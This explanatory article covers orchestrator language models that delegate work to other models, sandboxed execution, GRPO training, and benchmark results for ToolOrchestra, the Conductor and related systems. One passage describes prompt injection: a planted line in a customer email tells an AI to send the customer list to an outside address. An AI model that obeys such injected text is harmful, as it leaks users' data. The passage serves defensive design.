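# Orchestrator models and sandboxed code execution

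## What an orchestrator model is and what a sandbox is

An orchestrator model is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) trained to direct other models. It splits a task into parts, chooses which model or tool handles each part, decides how much information each one sees, and combines the results. Much of the work it assigns is programming, and the resulting code usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, network addresses, credentials and computing resources the code can access. Orchestration and sandboxing can each be used alone, but they are used together when a team of models has to produce a file and not just a chat reply.

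### From a folder of sales files to a report

Suppose a sales manager has a folder with twelve monthly spreadsheets and a few dozen customer emails, and asks an AI system for a report on which regions lost revenue and why. The request first reaches the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness passes text to the model, runs the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. In this case it also starts a sandbox and copies the folder into it.

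The orchestrator reads the request and a listing of the folder, then divides the job into parts: merge the spreadsheets and compute revenue by region, search the emails for reasons why customers left, and write the report. Each part goes to a worker, which is a model that carries out that part. The workers available to the orchestrator are its agent pool. A worker that is good at programming gets the spreadsheets and writes a short program. The harness runs the program in the sandbox, where it crashes because the March file has a column called "Area" where the others have "Region". The worker receives the error message and fixes the program. Meanwhile, a cheaper model reads the emails. A third worker receives both sets of results and writes the report, and the orchestrator may ask a fourth to check its figures against the spreadsheets. Once the orchestrator ends the job, the harness copies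 the report out of the sandbox and the manager opens it.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, and an artefact is a file or other lasting product of its work. The report is an artefact, as are spreadsheets, programs and changes to existing code. People use artefacts without seeing the steps that produced them. If the programming worker had dropped the March data instead of repairing the column name, a polished report might not have shown it. OpenAI's guide *Sandbox Agents* therefore tells developers to check generated artefacts before using them.

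The same guide describes a sandbox as a small computer system with a file system, a command line, installed software and controlled access to anything outside. It recommends keeping the harness outside the sandbox, so that approvals, billing and audit logs stay in trusted infrastructure while the sandbox only runs commands and holds files. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a risk of keeping them together. The company at first put everything into one container (a common form of isolation), so the code that Claude wrote ran next to access tokens, the digital keys to other services. Anyone who obtained those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container and the tokens to places that sandboxed code cannot reach.

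The attack Anthropic had in mind was prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing text that it wrongly follows as an instruction. One of the sales manager's customer emails might contain a line telling any AI system to send the customer list to an outside address. The model receives both the manager's request and the email as text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow only the request. OpenAI, in *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), advises developers to design agent systems on the assumption that such attempts will come. A sandbox does not make the model less likely to follow the injected line, but it limits the consequences, since code with no route to the outside address cannot send the list there. The sandbox offers no protection if the injected line changes the report's conclusions, because the report is supposed to leave the sandbox.

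### Routers, prompted lead agents and trained orchestrators

A router sends each request to one model and does not divide the work. Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, in *Doing More with Less*, a survey of the field, define it as a function that takes a query q and picks, from a set of models M,

the M with the highest s(q, M), subject to C(q, M) ≤ B,

where s scores how well a model would answer, C is what the answer would cost and B is the budget. Most routers choose before any model has answered. Others work as a cascade: a small model answers first, and the query moves to a larger one if the answer looks inadequate. Many people have used a router without knowing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes one that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request, and that OpenAI kept training on signals such as users switching models by hand. Given the sales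 folder, a router would pick one model and leave it the whole job.

Routers have proved hard to improve. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that their accuracies fell within a narrow range, far below that of an "oracle" that always picks the best model for the query. The routers had mostly learned which models are better on average, and little about which model suits a particular question. More data, larger encoders and further training raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of only 1.24 percentage points. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent routers, including a commercial one, did no better than sending every query to the best single model. The oracle's score is inflated because it chooses in hindsight and so gets credit for answers that were right by luck. Even so, choosing well among models is clearly difficult,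 and an orchestrator has to do it at every step.

Systems that divide the work began as pipelines whose stages people had fixed in advance. *HuggingGPT* (2023) used a language model to break a request into tasks, choose a specialised model for each from the public collection on the Hugging Face site, and write up the results once those models had run. The language model also worked out which tasks depended on which, but every request went through the same sequence of planning, selection, execution and response. Worked examples in the prompt showed the language model how to plan.

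By 2025 developers were letting a general model choose the sequence of steps. They give the model instructions on how to delegate, without training it further, and it decides the rest as it goes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, is the best-known account of this approach. In that system, a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, which are workers created on demand with their own instructions, context and tools. The subagents search in parallel, and the lead agent reads what they return and decides whether to start more. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal evaluation. For example, it listed the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a task the single agent failed with slow, one-at-a-time searches.

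The 90.2% gain was expensive. Vendors charge by the token, a word fragment that models read or write, and by Anthropic's figures a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. It is not clear how much of the gain is due to good delegation and how much to the larger token budget. Anthropic leans towards the budget, because token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. The company also thought most programming tasks were a poor fit for multi-agent systems at the time, because fewer of their parts can run in parallel.

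Unlike a prompted lead agent, a trained orchestrator has its weights updated according to how well its delegation worked. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) argues that this training is necessary because prompted models make skewed choices. When prompted to distribute work, GPT-5 sent most of it to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, relied heavily on GPT-5 regardless of cost. The skew hurt performance. GPT-5 with search and a code interpreter scored 35.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, but only 21.2% when it could also call other models.

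That is good evidence against plain instructions but weaker evidence against careful ones. Anthropic's early lead agents also delegated badly, in one case starting 50 subagents for a simple query, and the engineers corrected much of this by rewriting the prompt. Their rules assigned one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to finding a simple fact, two to four subagents to a comparison, and more than ten subagents to complex research. Training offers a way to find such rules without a person watching the failures and writing the rules, and perhaps to find rules that no one would have written.

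### What an orchestrator decides

Whether prompted or trained, an orchestrator has to settle the following for each task:

- What the subtasks are, and whether to divide the work at all.
- Which worker gets each subtask. Price and speed matter here as well as ability.
- What context the worker sees. The writer of the sales report needs the revenue table but probably not the program that made it.
- Which tools the worker may use, such as web search or the command line of the sandbox.
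- In what order the parts run, and which can run at the same time.
- When to stop.

Subtasks need careful wording. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the lead agent wrote only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In Sakana AI's *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, the trained model names a worker, writes its subtask and also chooses its context by specifying which earlier messages the worker can see.

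Few systems learn all of these decisions. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides them slightly differently, into when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Among 84 works collected through May 2026, Zhang found methods that train each of the first four decisions but none that explicitly trains when to stop. The systems stopped after a fixed number of steps or when an external check passed. Ordinary training presumably still affects this decision indirectly, since attempts that end too early tend to fail.

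### How a model learns from results

Orchestrators learn mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete recorded attempt is called a rollout. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is right, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so no one has to judge which subtasks were sensible or which worker was the right choice. However, training then requires tasks with checkable answers, such as the revenue of the northern region. It is much harder to check whether the report explains the decline well.

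A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the task may have been easy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Su and colleagues credit to the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, deals with this by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with one another. Each rollout gets an advantage:

A = (R − mean R) / std R

R is the reward of that rollout, mean R is the average reward in the group, and std R is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The advantage therefore measures how much better or worse an attempt went than the model's other attempts at the same task, in standard deviations. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how well an attempt should go, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

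Suppose the orchestrator attempts the sales task eight times and gets the figures right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the choices in the two successful rollouts more likely and those in the six failures somewhat less likely. If six of the eight had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only +0.58 and each failure −1.73, because rare outcomes, good or bad, change the weights most. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from them. Su and colleagues discard groups whose rewards hardly vary. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can change the model's behaviour, so that one lucky group doesn't undo earlier learning.

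### Who deserves the credit

GRPO gives one number to a whole rollout, though a rollout may contain hundreds of decisions by several models. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) defines the credit assignment problem as working back from a system's result to each contributor's share of it. The standard extension of GRPO to several agents does not attempt this. It applies the rollout's advantage to every output of every agent that took part, as *Dr. MAS* (2026) explains. If one worker drops the March figures from a report and another restores them, the report is right, and training encourages both the mistake and the correction. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the same problem in pairs where one model reasons and another writes the answer, since both get the same signal even when one of them did harm.

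Rewarding only the agent whose answer the system used creates a different problem, because the reward may not match what the agent contributed. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) describe a system that uses one agent's answer 80% of the time and a second agent's 20%. If both answers are right, the first agent receives an average reward of 0.8 but contributes nothing, because the system would have succeeded without it. If the first is wrong and the second right, removing the first would raise the system's success rate from 20% to 100%, so its contribution is −0.8. In that case, rewarding only the chosen agent gives the first agent zero, and sharing the reward gives it 0.2 on average.

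Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average. However, the updates are noisy because each one also reflects random variation in the other agents' outputs. Rewarding only the chosen agent is biased because it teaches agents to get chosen. Ben-Gal and Tong instead subtract from the shared reward an estimate of the system's performance that doesn't depend on the agent's own output. This leaves the average direction unchanged and can reduce the noise. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics, teams of nine agents learned faster with one such signal than with the shared reward, while no signal stood out for teams of three. This is consistent with the idea that the noise problem grows with the number of agents, though it is a single set of experiments.

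A simpler option is to train only the orchestrator and keep the workers frozen, so that training does not update them. Zhang found this the most common choice. The workers then become part of the environment, like the sandbox or a search engine, and no one has to divide the reward among them. However, the orchestrator's own decisions still share a single reward. When it starts a subagent and the task succeeds, there is no otherwise identical attempt without the subagent to compare against. Other rollouts in the group may have succeeded without the subagent, but they will usually have differed in other ways too.

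## How NVIDIA trained Orchestrator-8B to choose among larger models

ToolOrchestra, from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, trains one model, Orchestrator-8B, while keeping all its workers frozen, and gives each rollout a single reward. Orchestrator-8B has 8 billion parameters, and many of its workers, including OpenAI's GPT-5, are far larger. Su and colleagues published the ToolOrchestra paper in November 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The weights are public, though NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B* model card limits their use to research and development.

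Su and colleagues hypothesized that a small model could direct larger ones well enough if it was trained when to call on them. Using a small orchestrator also saves money, because it runs on every turn and the expensive models run only when it calls them.

### One call at a time

Orchestrator-8B works in a loop. On each turn it writes reasoning about the state of the task, makes a tool call and reads the result. The loop ends when the environment signals that the task is over, or after 50 turns.

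In a graph theory example from the paper, a user who wants to keep costs down asks for the Alon–Tarsi number of a very large graph. The orchestrator looks up the definition with a cheap local search, then queries a model for an upper bound for graphs of that kind. It bases each call on what the earlier calls returned and never plans the whole task.

Every tool and model the orchestrator can call is listed in the same format, with a name, a description in plain English and a list of parameters. The tools include web search, local search, a sandboxed Python interpreter and functions such as checking a flight's status. The models include specialised ones for mathematics and programming, and general ones such as GPT-5. A developer can therefore add a new model by adding an entry.

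The orchestrator uses the descriptions to find out what each model is good at. To write them, Su and colleagues ran each model on ten randomly chosen training tasks, then had another language model summarize the tasks, attempts and results. The description of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, lists biology as a strength, and exact chemical names and occasional mistakes in function parameters as weaknesses. Ten tasks are little evidence for such a detailed description, and the assessment of biology may rest on one or two questions. During training, the reward can make up for a misleading description, since calls to an unsuitable model tend to fail. But when the orchestrator is given a new model after training, it has only the description to rely on.

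### Synthetic tasks with checkable results

Few tasks involve several tools and also have results that can be checked automatically. Su and colleagues took part of their training data from GeneralThought-430K, a public collection of questions, and had GPT-5 judge whether the orchestrator's answers were right. They used language models to build the rest, a dataset they called ToolScale.

A language model creates ToolScale tasks by first generating a database for a domain, such as cinema bookings, and functions for reading and changing it. It then lists things a customer might want and uses entries in the database to turn them into specific tasks. One task is to cancel a particular customer's ticket and refund it in full. Each task comes with a "golden" list of function calls that carries it out. Another model makes the tasks harder by adding constraints.

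A rollout solves a ToolScale task only if it passes three tests:

- The database ends up with the same contents as it would after the golden calls.
- The rollout mentions a piece of information that the task requires, such as the size of a refund.
- The rollout operates on every database entry that the golden calls operate on.

Su and colleagues threw out tasks whose golden calls produced an error, tasks that language models failed in all eight attempts, and tasks that needed no action. This removes many broken tasks but also some that are merely hard, and it would miss a wrong golden solution if the models tended to make the same mistake.

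ToolScale has 4,063 tasks in ten domains, from finance to weather. Training needed surprisingly few of them. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* reports 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts. The training ran on 16 H100 chips.

Each training example offered a random selection of the tools and varied their prices, which came from the price lists of ten companies that host models. With a fixed list of tools and prices, the orchestrator could have learned to default to a model such as GPT-5 and ignore the descriptions and prices.

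### A reward that includes price

For every rollout, the training code records how many times the orchestrator called each tool, whether it solved the task, how much it spent and how long it took. Cost and time get a minus sign so that a higher number is always better. The code then rescales each measurement m to between 0 and 1 within the group of rollouts for the same task:

m′ = (m − min m) / (max m − min m)

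If every rollout in the group has the same value, m′ is set to 0. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = p₁m′₁ + p₂m′₂ + … if the rollout solved the task, and R = 0 if it did not.

The weights p₁, p₂, … form the preference vector. Each is between 0 and 1 and represents how much the user cares about its measurement. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages as usual.

Take a user who gives correctness a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else 0. The orchestrator attempts the task three times:

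| Cost of rollout | Solved? | Outcome term | Cost term | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | yes | 1 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | 1.5 | +0.89 |
| $0.30 | yes | 1 × 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.51 |
| $0.50 | no | n/a | n/a | 0 | −1.40 |

The update makes both correct rollouts more likely, especially the cheaper one. If the $0.50 rollout had also been correct, all three would have had the same outcome, so the outcome term would have dropped to 0, leaving only cost. The rewards would then be 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the advantages +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The update would discourage the $0.50 rollout almost as strongly as it did when the answer was wrong. On tasks that the orchestrator can already solve reliably, training therefore teaches it almost entirely to save money, which probably explains much of the fall in cost that Su and colleagues measured.

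The reward has no term for side effects. Two rollouts that reach the same answer at the same cost and speed, with the same number of calls to each tool, score the same even if the code in one of them deleted a file. ToolScale's database comparison would detect an unwanted change to the simulated database, but no similar check covers the rest of the training data or anything outside the database.

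The paper's sample user preference has a related weakness. In it, a company employee says that their server holds confidential information and asks the system to avoid outside services as far as possible. The matching preference vector gives a weight of 1 to local search and to two open models that the company could host itself, and 0 to everything else, including web search and OpenAI's models. Weights cannot be negative, and a call with a weight of 0 simply adds nothing to the reward. A rollout that uses local search and also sends a confidential phrase to a web search engine therefore scores as well as one that stays inside the company.

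The same vector rewards extra calls to the favoured tools, whether or not the task needs them. Orchestrator-8B made 1.8 local search calls per task, against 0.8 for the untrained model, though the low price of local search could explain the increase just as well. In the version of the paper submitted to the ICLR conference, Su and colleagues wrote that the system adds no privacy or security risks beyond those of the models and services it uses. That seems too generous, because a single request can now reach several companies, and a model trained mainly for accuracy, price and speed decides which ones.

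### What the training changed

Su and colleagues tested the orchestrator on three benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, FRAMES and τ²-Bench. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require information from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. The table shows the average cost and time per question over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
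|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools | 23.4 | 66.3 | n/a | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted to orchestrate | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted to orchestrate | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to orchestrate | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

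All of these models now have stronger successors, so the differences between rows are more informative than the scores. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because Su and colleagues trained Orchestrator-8B from Qwen3-8B and both models had the same tools and workers. Training added 6.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 7.4 on FRAMES and 7.9 on τ²-Bench, and cut the cost by two thirds.

The savings came from making fewer tool calls, especially to GPT-5. Before training, Qwen3-8B made about 12 calls per task, half of them to GPT-5. After training, Orchestrator-8B made about 8, including 1.6 to GPT-5, 1.7 to the cheaper GPT-5-mini and 1.3 to Qwen3-32B. It hardly ever used the specialised mathematics models. The untrained model already got decent results by handing nearly everything to GPT-5, and training taught it when that was unnecessary.

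### Do models favour their relatives?

GPT-5 did worse as a prompted orchestrator than it did with no tools at all. Su and colleagues put this down to biased delegation. In a pilot study on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they told GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B to get the best results at the lowest cost and offered each of them four models to call:

| Share of model calls going to | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
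|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as orchestrator | 32% | 66% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B as orchestrator | 73% | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| Orchestrator-8B | 33% | 33% | 27% | 6% |

The ToolOrchestra paper describes GPT-5's overuse of itself and its close relatives as self-enhancement bias, a term from research on using language models as judges.

GPT-5's choices as an orchestrator are lopsided, but it is less clear that shared model family is the reason. GPT-5-mini is cheap and capable, and an orchestrator told to save money might pick it for those reasons alone. The full benchmark runs give mixed evidence. Llama-3.3-70B made 4.8 of its 11.7 calls per task to another copy of itself and only 1.8 to the much stronger GPT-5, which does look like a preference for its own family. But Qwen3-235B called GPT-5 more often than all the smaller Qwen models combined, and Claude Opus 4.1 had no models from its own family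 in the pool. Hiding the models' names from the orchestrator would be a simple way to separate the effect of family from that of price.

How well GPT-5 performs as a prompted orchestrator also depends on the set-up. *SkillOrchestra* (2026), a later project from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Salesforce, tested it in that role following ToolOrchestra's protocol. GPT-5 scored 74.6% on FRAMES, compared with the 57.5% that Su and colleagues had measured. A gap of 17 points is too large to be noise, and a fixed inability to delegate should have shown up in both tests, so the prompt or how the tools were organised probably accounts for a good part of the original result. This weakens the case that orchestration needs training, at least to the extent that it rests on GPT-5's poor result.

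### Did it beat GPT-5?

NVIDIA and the paper both advertise that Orchestrator-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, 37.1% to 35.1%. However, Orchestrator-8B could call GPT-5 as one of its tools. The experiment therefore compares GPT-5 using search and a code interpreter with a less expensive model that delegates some of the work to GPT-5 and other models. The second arrangement is useful because it cost less than a third as much and took less than half the time, but the result doesn't show that the small model reasons better than GPT-5 by itself. Qwen3-8B without NVIDIA's training scored 4.7% with only search and code tools.

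The two-point lead is also uncertain. Su and colleagues tested only the text questions, leaving out the 10–14% of the benchmark that needs images, and they give no error bars. The full benchmark has 2,500 questions, so if they ran the whole text subset, sampling error would be about one point on each score. RestGPT, an older prompting framework, raised GPT-5's score to 35.6% with the same basic tools, though at 47.4 cents per question.

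On τ²-Bench, Orchestrator-8B scored 80.2%, which is higher than the 77.7% Su and colleagues measured for GPT-5 but lower than the 84.2% OpenAI reported. Su and colleagues could not reproduce OpenAI's score, so they used their own for the comparison.

Much of Orchestrator-8B's performance came from the models it called. In a harder test, Su and colleagues replaced those models with a set it had not seen in training, which included Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini and GPT-4o but not GPT-5. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0%, below GPT-5 with no tools. Its score on τ²-Bench fell to 48.8%, but its score on FRAMES held up well at 73.8%.

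The orchestrator still outperformed other ways of using the same models. With the new pool, it beat all six prompted orchestrators on every benchmark, and the best of those six scored 17.8% on Humanity's Last Exam. It also beat Claude Opus 4.1 working alone with basic tools, which had scored 19.8%, at less than half the cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was probably the strongest model in the new pool, as GPT-5 was in the old one. In both cases the orchestrator finished about two points ahead of the strongest worker for much less money, which is a more modest claim than the headline but better supported.

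Other tests of flexibility are less convincing. Orchestrator-8B's scores barely changed under a price list it had not seen in training, but the prompted models' scores barely changed either, so the price change may have been too mild to reveal much. Orchestrator-8B also scored highest on following user preferences, for example 46.7 against 40.2 for Claude Opus 4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. However, this measure gives zero to any failed task, which favors more accurate systems.

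Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try a larger orchestrator or test theirs on code generation or using websites. Orchestrator-8B could run code as a step towards an answer, but none of the benchmarks required it to produce a working program.

### Written notes instead of new weights

*SkillOrchestra* gives the orchestrator a handbook without changing its weights. To write the handbook, the system runs the same question several times with different workers. When one attempt succeeds and another fails, a language model compares them and names the skill that made the difference, such as symbolic logic. The system then counts how often each worker succeeds and fails at each skill. It later merges two skills if each worker's success rates on them are indistinguishable, and splits a skill if results vary widely from question to question.

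When a new task comes in, the orchestrator first decides whether it needs to search, write code or answer. It then works out which skills this step calls for and picks the worker with the highest value of

estimated success rate − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose that one model succeeds 80% of the time at the skill in question and has a cost score of 0.5, while another succeeds 70% of the time with a cost score of 0.1. With λ = 0.5 the values are 0.55 and 0.65, so the cheaper model gets the job.

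With the same Qwen3-8B as orchestrator, *SkillOrchestra* scored 84.3% on FRAMES at a total cost of $72.70, while ToolOrchestra scored 76.3% at $92.70. Building *SkillOrchestra*'s handbook also cost about 300 times less than training Orchestrator-8B. The comparison may be unfair to Orchestrator-8B. In its tests on simpler routing tasks, *SkillOrchestra* learned from a few dozen examples of each benchmark. If it did the same with FRAMES, it had an advantage over Orchestrator-8B, whose training data came from elsewhere.

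In the FRAMES runs, Orchestrator-8B sent 99.7% of its search calls to GPT-5-mini and 97.9% of its answer calls to GPT-5. *SkillOrchestra* calls this routing collapse, meaning that an orchestrator keeps picking one option when others offer better value. The mix of models looks balanced when all the calls are added together, as in Su and colleagues' charts, but on this benchmark the policy comes close to two fixed rules, one for search and one for answers. Relying on one model is not always a mistake, and *SkillOrchestra* itself sent every search call to Qwen3-32B, the cheapest model available. It differed more from Orchestrator-8B in its answer calls, using GPT-5 for only 58.4% of them and cheaper or specialised models for the rest.

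A handbook also has practical advantages over trained weights, because people can read and correct it and can move it from one orchestrator to another. In the routing tests, a handbook learned with a 3-billion-parameter model raised the average accuracy of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.5% to 58.0% without further training. Anthropic's engineers improved their lead agent by writing rules for delegation, and *SkillOrchestra* suggests that a system can collect many such rules for itself. However, a handbook doesn't adjust the model's own judgement about how to read the situation. A weak orchestrator that misidentifies the skill a step needs will choose the wrong worker, so *SkillOrchestra* picks a simpler or more detailed handbook to suit each orchestrator.

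### Comparing decisions from the same starting point

ToolOrchestra gives each rollout a single reward, which leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making rollouts branch. Its orchestrator proposes a milestone (an intermediate goal), then a plan that assigns subtasks to workers and specifies which subtasks depend on others. Workers carry out independent subtasks in parallel. The orchestrator then reads the results and either proposes the next milestone or finishes.

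During training, the system collects several complete rollouts. It then picks a milestone or plan at random, keeps the steps before it, has the orchestrator decide again, and reruns the steps after it. With the sales report, two branches might share the same merged spreadsheets and differ only in the plan for searching the emails. Later steps still vary by chance, so the system uses all the rollouts that descend from a decision to evaluate it.

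Each decision gets three separate rewards. The first compares the cost of what followed with the average for its sibling branches. The second is 1 if the milestone or plan was well formed and executable, and 0 otherwise. The third, for performance, estimates the probability that the decision is better than one that failed every time in the same number of attempts. This takes the amount of evidence into account, so one success in one attempt gives 0.83 and four in four give 0.996, though a plain average would treat them alike. Two successes in four give 0.92, more than one success in one attempt.

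Across seven benchmarks, Liu and colleagues' method beat the best competing method by 0.7 to 3.8 points and achieved 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per price-weighted token. When they replaced the branches with ordinary independent rollouts, token use rose and scores fell by 3.5 points in mathematics, 4.2 in simulated household and shopping tasks, and 4.2 on research questions. Removing the cost reward did little harm to scores but increased token use by 24–82%. Adding the three rewards together before normalising them, which is close to what ToolOrchestra does, lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.0 points.

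They did not include ToolOrchestra in their comparison, and the two systems' absolute scores are not comparable because the systems used different workers. On Humanity's Last Exam, their system scored 7.8% with small Qwen workers and 26.2% when they switched the workers to GPT-5-mini without retraining the orchestrator.

Their orchestrator received only anonymous profiles of its two workers, listing abilities and costs, so it couldn't favour one for its brand or family name. It kept using both workers throughout training. The cheaper worker's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a mathematics benchmark and fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to cause routing collapse, although a pool of two workers is a much easier test than the one Orchestrator-8B faced.

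## How Sakana's Conductor writes a whole workflow in advance

Orchestrator-8B chooses one call at a time, whereas the Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Japanese company Sakana AI, reads the question once and writes a complete workflow of up to five steps. Ordinary software then carries out the workflow. Sakana AI released its paper on the Conductor in December 2025, and the ICLR conference accepted it for 2026.

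After some reasoning in plain text, the Conductor writes three lists of equal length: the workers' numbers, their subtasks, and their access lists, which determine what each worker can read of the earlier steps. The paper's main example is a programming exercise about subarrays, which are unbroken stretches of an array. A subarray is "complete" if it has as many distinct values as the whole array, and the exercise is to count the complete ones. The Conductor's plan had two steps:

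| Step | Worker | Subtask | Access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Develop an efficient algorithm for the count | empty |
| 2 | 0 | Implement the previous worker's algorithm in Python | all |

Worker 0 receives the first subtask and worker 2's reply as if they were earlier messages in a chat. Worker 0's program goes to the user as the final answer. The Conductor writes no code and, in the basic version, never receives the program.

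### Chains, trees and independent attempts

In the standard version, an access list is either empty or "all". With the lists *empty, all, all*, the workers form a chain, where the second might check the first one's solution and the third correct it. With *empty, empty, all*, they form a small tree. In one example, the task is to find how much more Pam pays for five $20 tickets at 30% off than Susan pays for four at 25% off. One worker computes Susan's $60, another computes Pam's $70 without seeing the first result, and a third subtracts Susan's total from Pam's.

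The same lists produce independent attempts if the first two workers get the same question. The Conductor did this with a yes-or-no question from medical research and had a third worker compare the answers. Keeping the attempts separate prevents one worker's mistake from influencing the other, but the third worker still has to recognise the better answer. Sakana AI found that this step was a weakness of Mixture-of-Agents, an older method in which one model combines answers from every worker, because wrong answers from the weaker workers often misled that model.

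A workflow using these lists can't have two separate chains that meet only at the end, because "all" would show the second chain the first one's work. Sakana AI also trained a version that could name individual steps, such as 0, 2 and 3. It learned to use the finer lists, but its accuracy was 61.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, compared with 64.3% for the simple version. The two versions differed by less than a point on three other benchmarks. Finer control may have little to improve in workflows of at most five steps.

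### Learning from three possible rewards

A workflow earns 0 if the software cannot read the three lists, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. GRPO then compares 64 workflows for the same question. Suppose 8 are unreadable, 40 give a wrong answer and 16 give the right one. The mean reward is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so the advantages are −1.88, −0.21 and +1.46. The update strongly discourages unreadable workflows and only mildly discourages readable ones that give a wrong answer. Once every workflow is readable, GRPO computes the same advantages whether a wrong answer earns 0.5 or 0.

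Sakana AI trained the Conductor from Qwen2.5-7B, using a set of 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning. Each of the 200 training iterations used 256 workflows, 64 for each of four problems. This produced 51,200 workflows, but problems were drawn only 800 times, so training cannot have reached all 960. The Conductor itself needed just two H100 chips. The workers were a larger expense, since they included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four open models.

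The Conductor has only numbers to identify its workers, so it cannot rely on familiar brand names and has to learn from rewards what each worker is good at.

Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but seldom included checks. By the end, it was assigning planners, telling workers to show their reasoning, and adding steps to verify and refine the result. It typically used three or four steps for LiveCodeBench, often with Gemini and Claude as planners and GPT-5 writing the final code. For MMLU's multiple-choice questions, it typically used one or two steps. The average workflow had only three steps, even though the reward has no term for cost.

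Sakana AI overstates the case when it describes these strategies as emerging naturally from the reward. The Conductor's prompt suggests refining an earlier solution as a possible subtask and includes four worked examples, some of which end with a verification step. Without the examples, accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 64.3% to 54.9%. Training evidently taught the Conductor when to use such steps and which models to assign them to, but the idea of checking was already in the prompt.

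### How far it beat its workers

In the main test, every worker could reason for as long as its settings allowed. The last column averages seven benchmarks, including three not shown in the table.

| System | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | BigCodeBench (%) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.5 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 37.2 | 65.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2 | 84.8 | 78.3 | 37.5 | 70.97 |
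| GPT-5 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 90.8 | 32.8 | 74.78 |
| Conductor | 83.9 | 87.5 | 93.3 | 37.9 | 77.27 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and this version of BigCodeBench has 148 hard programming tasks. The Conductor led on all seven benchmarks, but some margins were tiny. It led by less than one problem on AIME and beat Gemini by about five questions on GPQA Diamond.

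A much simpler system that sent each benchmark to the worker best at it would average 75.8. Knowing which model suits which kind of test could therefore explain about 1 point of the Conductor's 2.5-point lead over GPT-5, but not the other 1.5.

These results were records in 2025. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), which describes Sakana AI's commercial models that partly build on the Conductor, lists single models scoring 85–89% on LiveCodeBench and 92–94% on GPQA Diamond.

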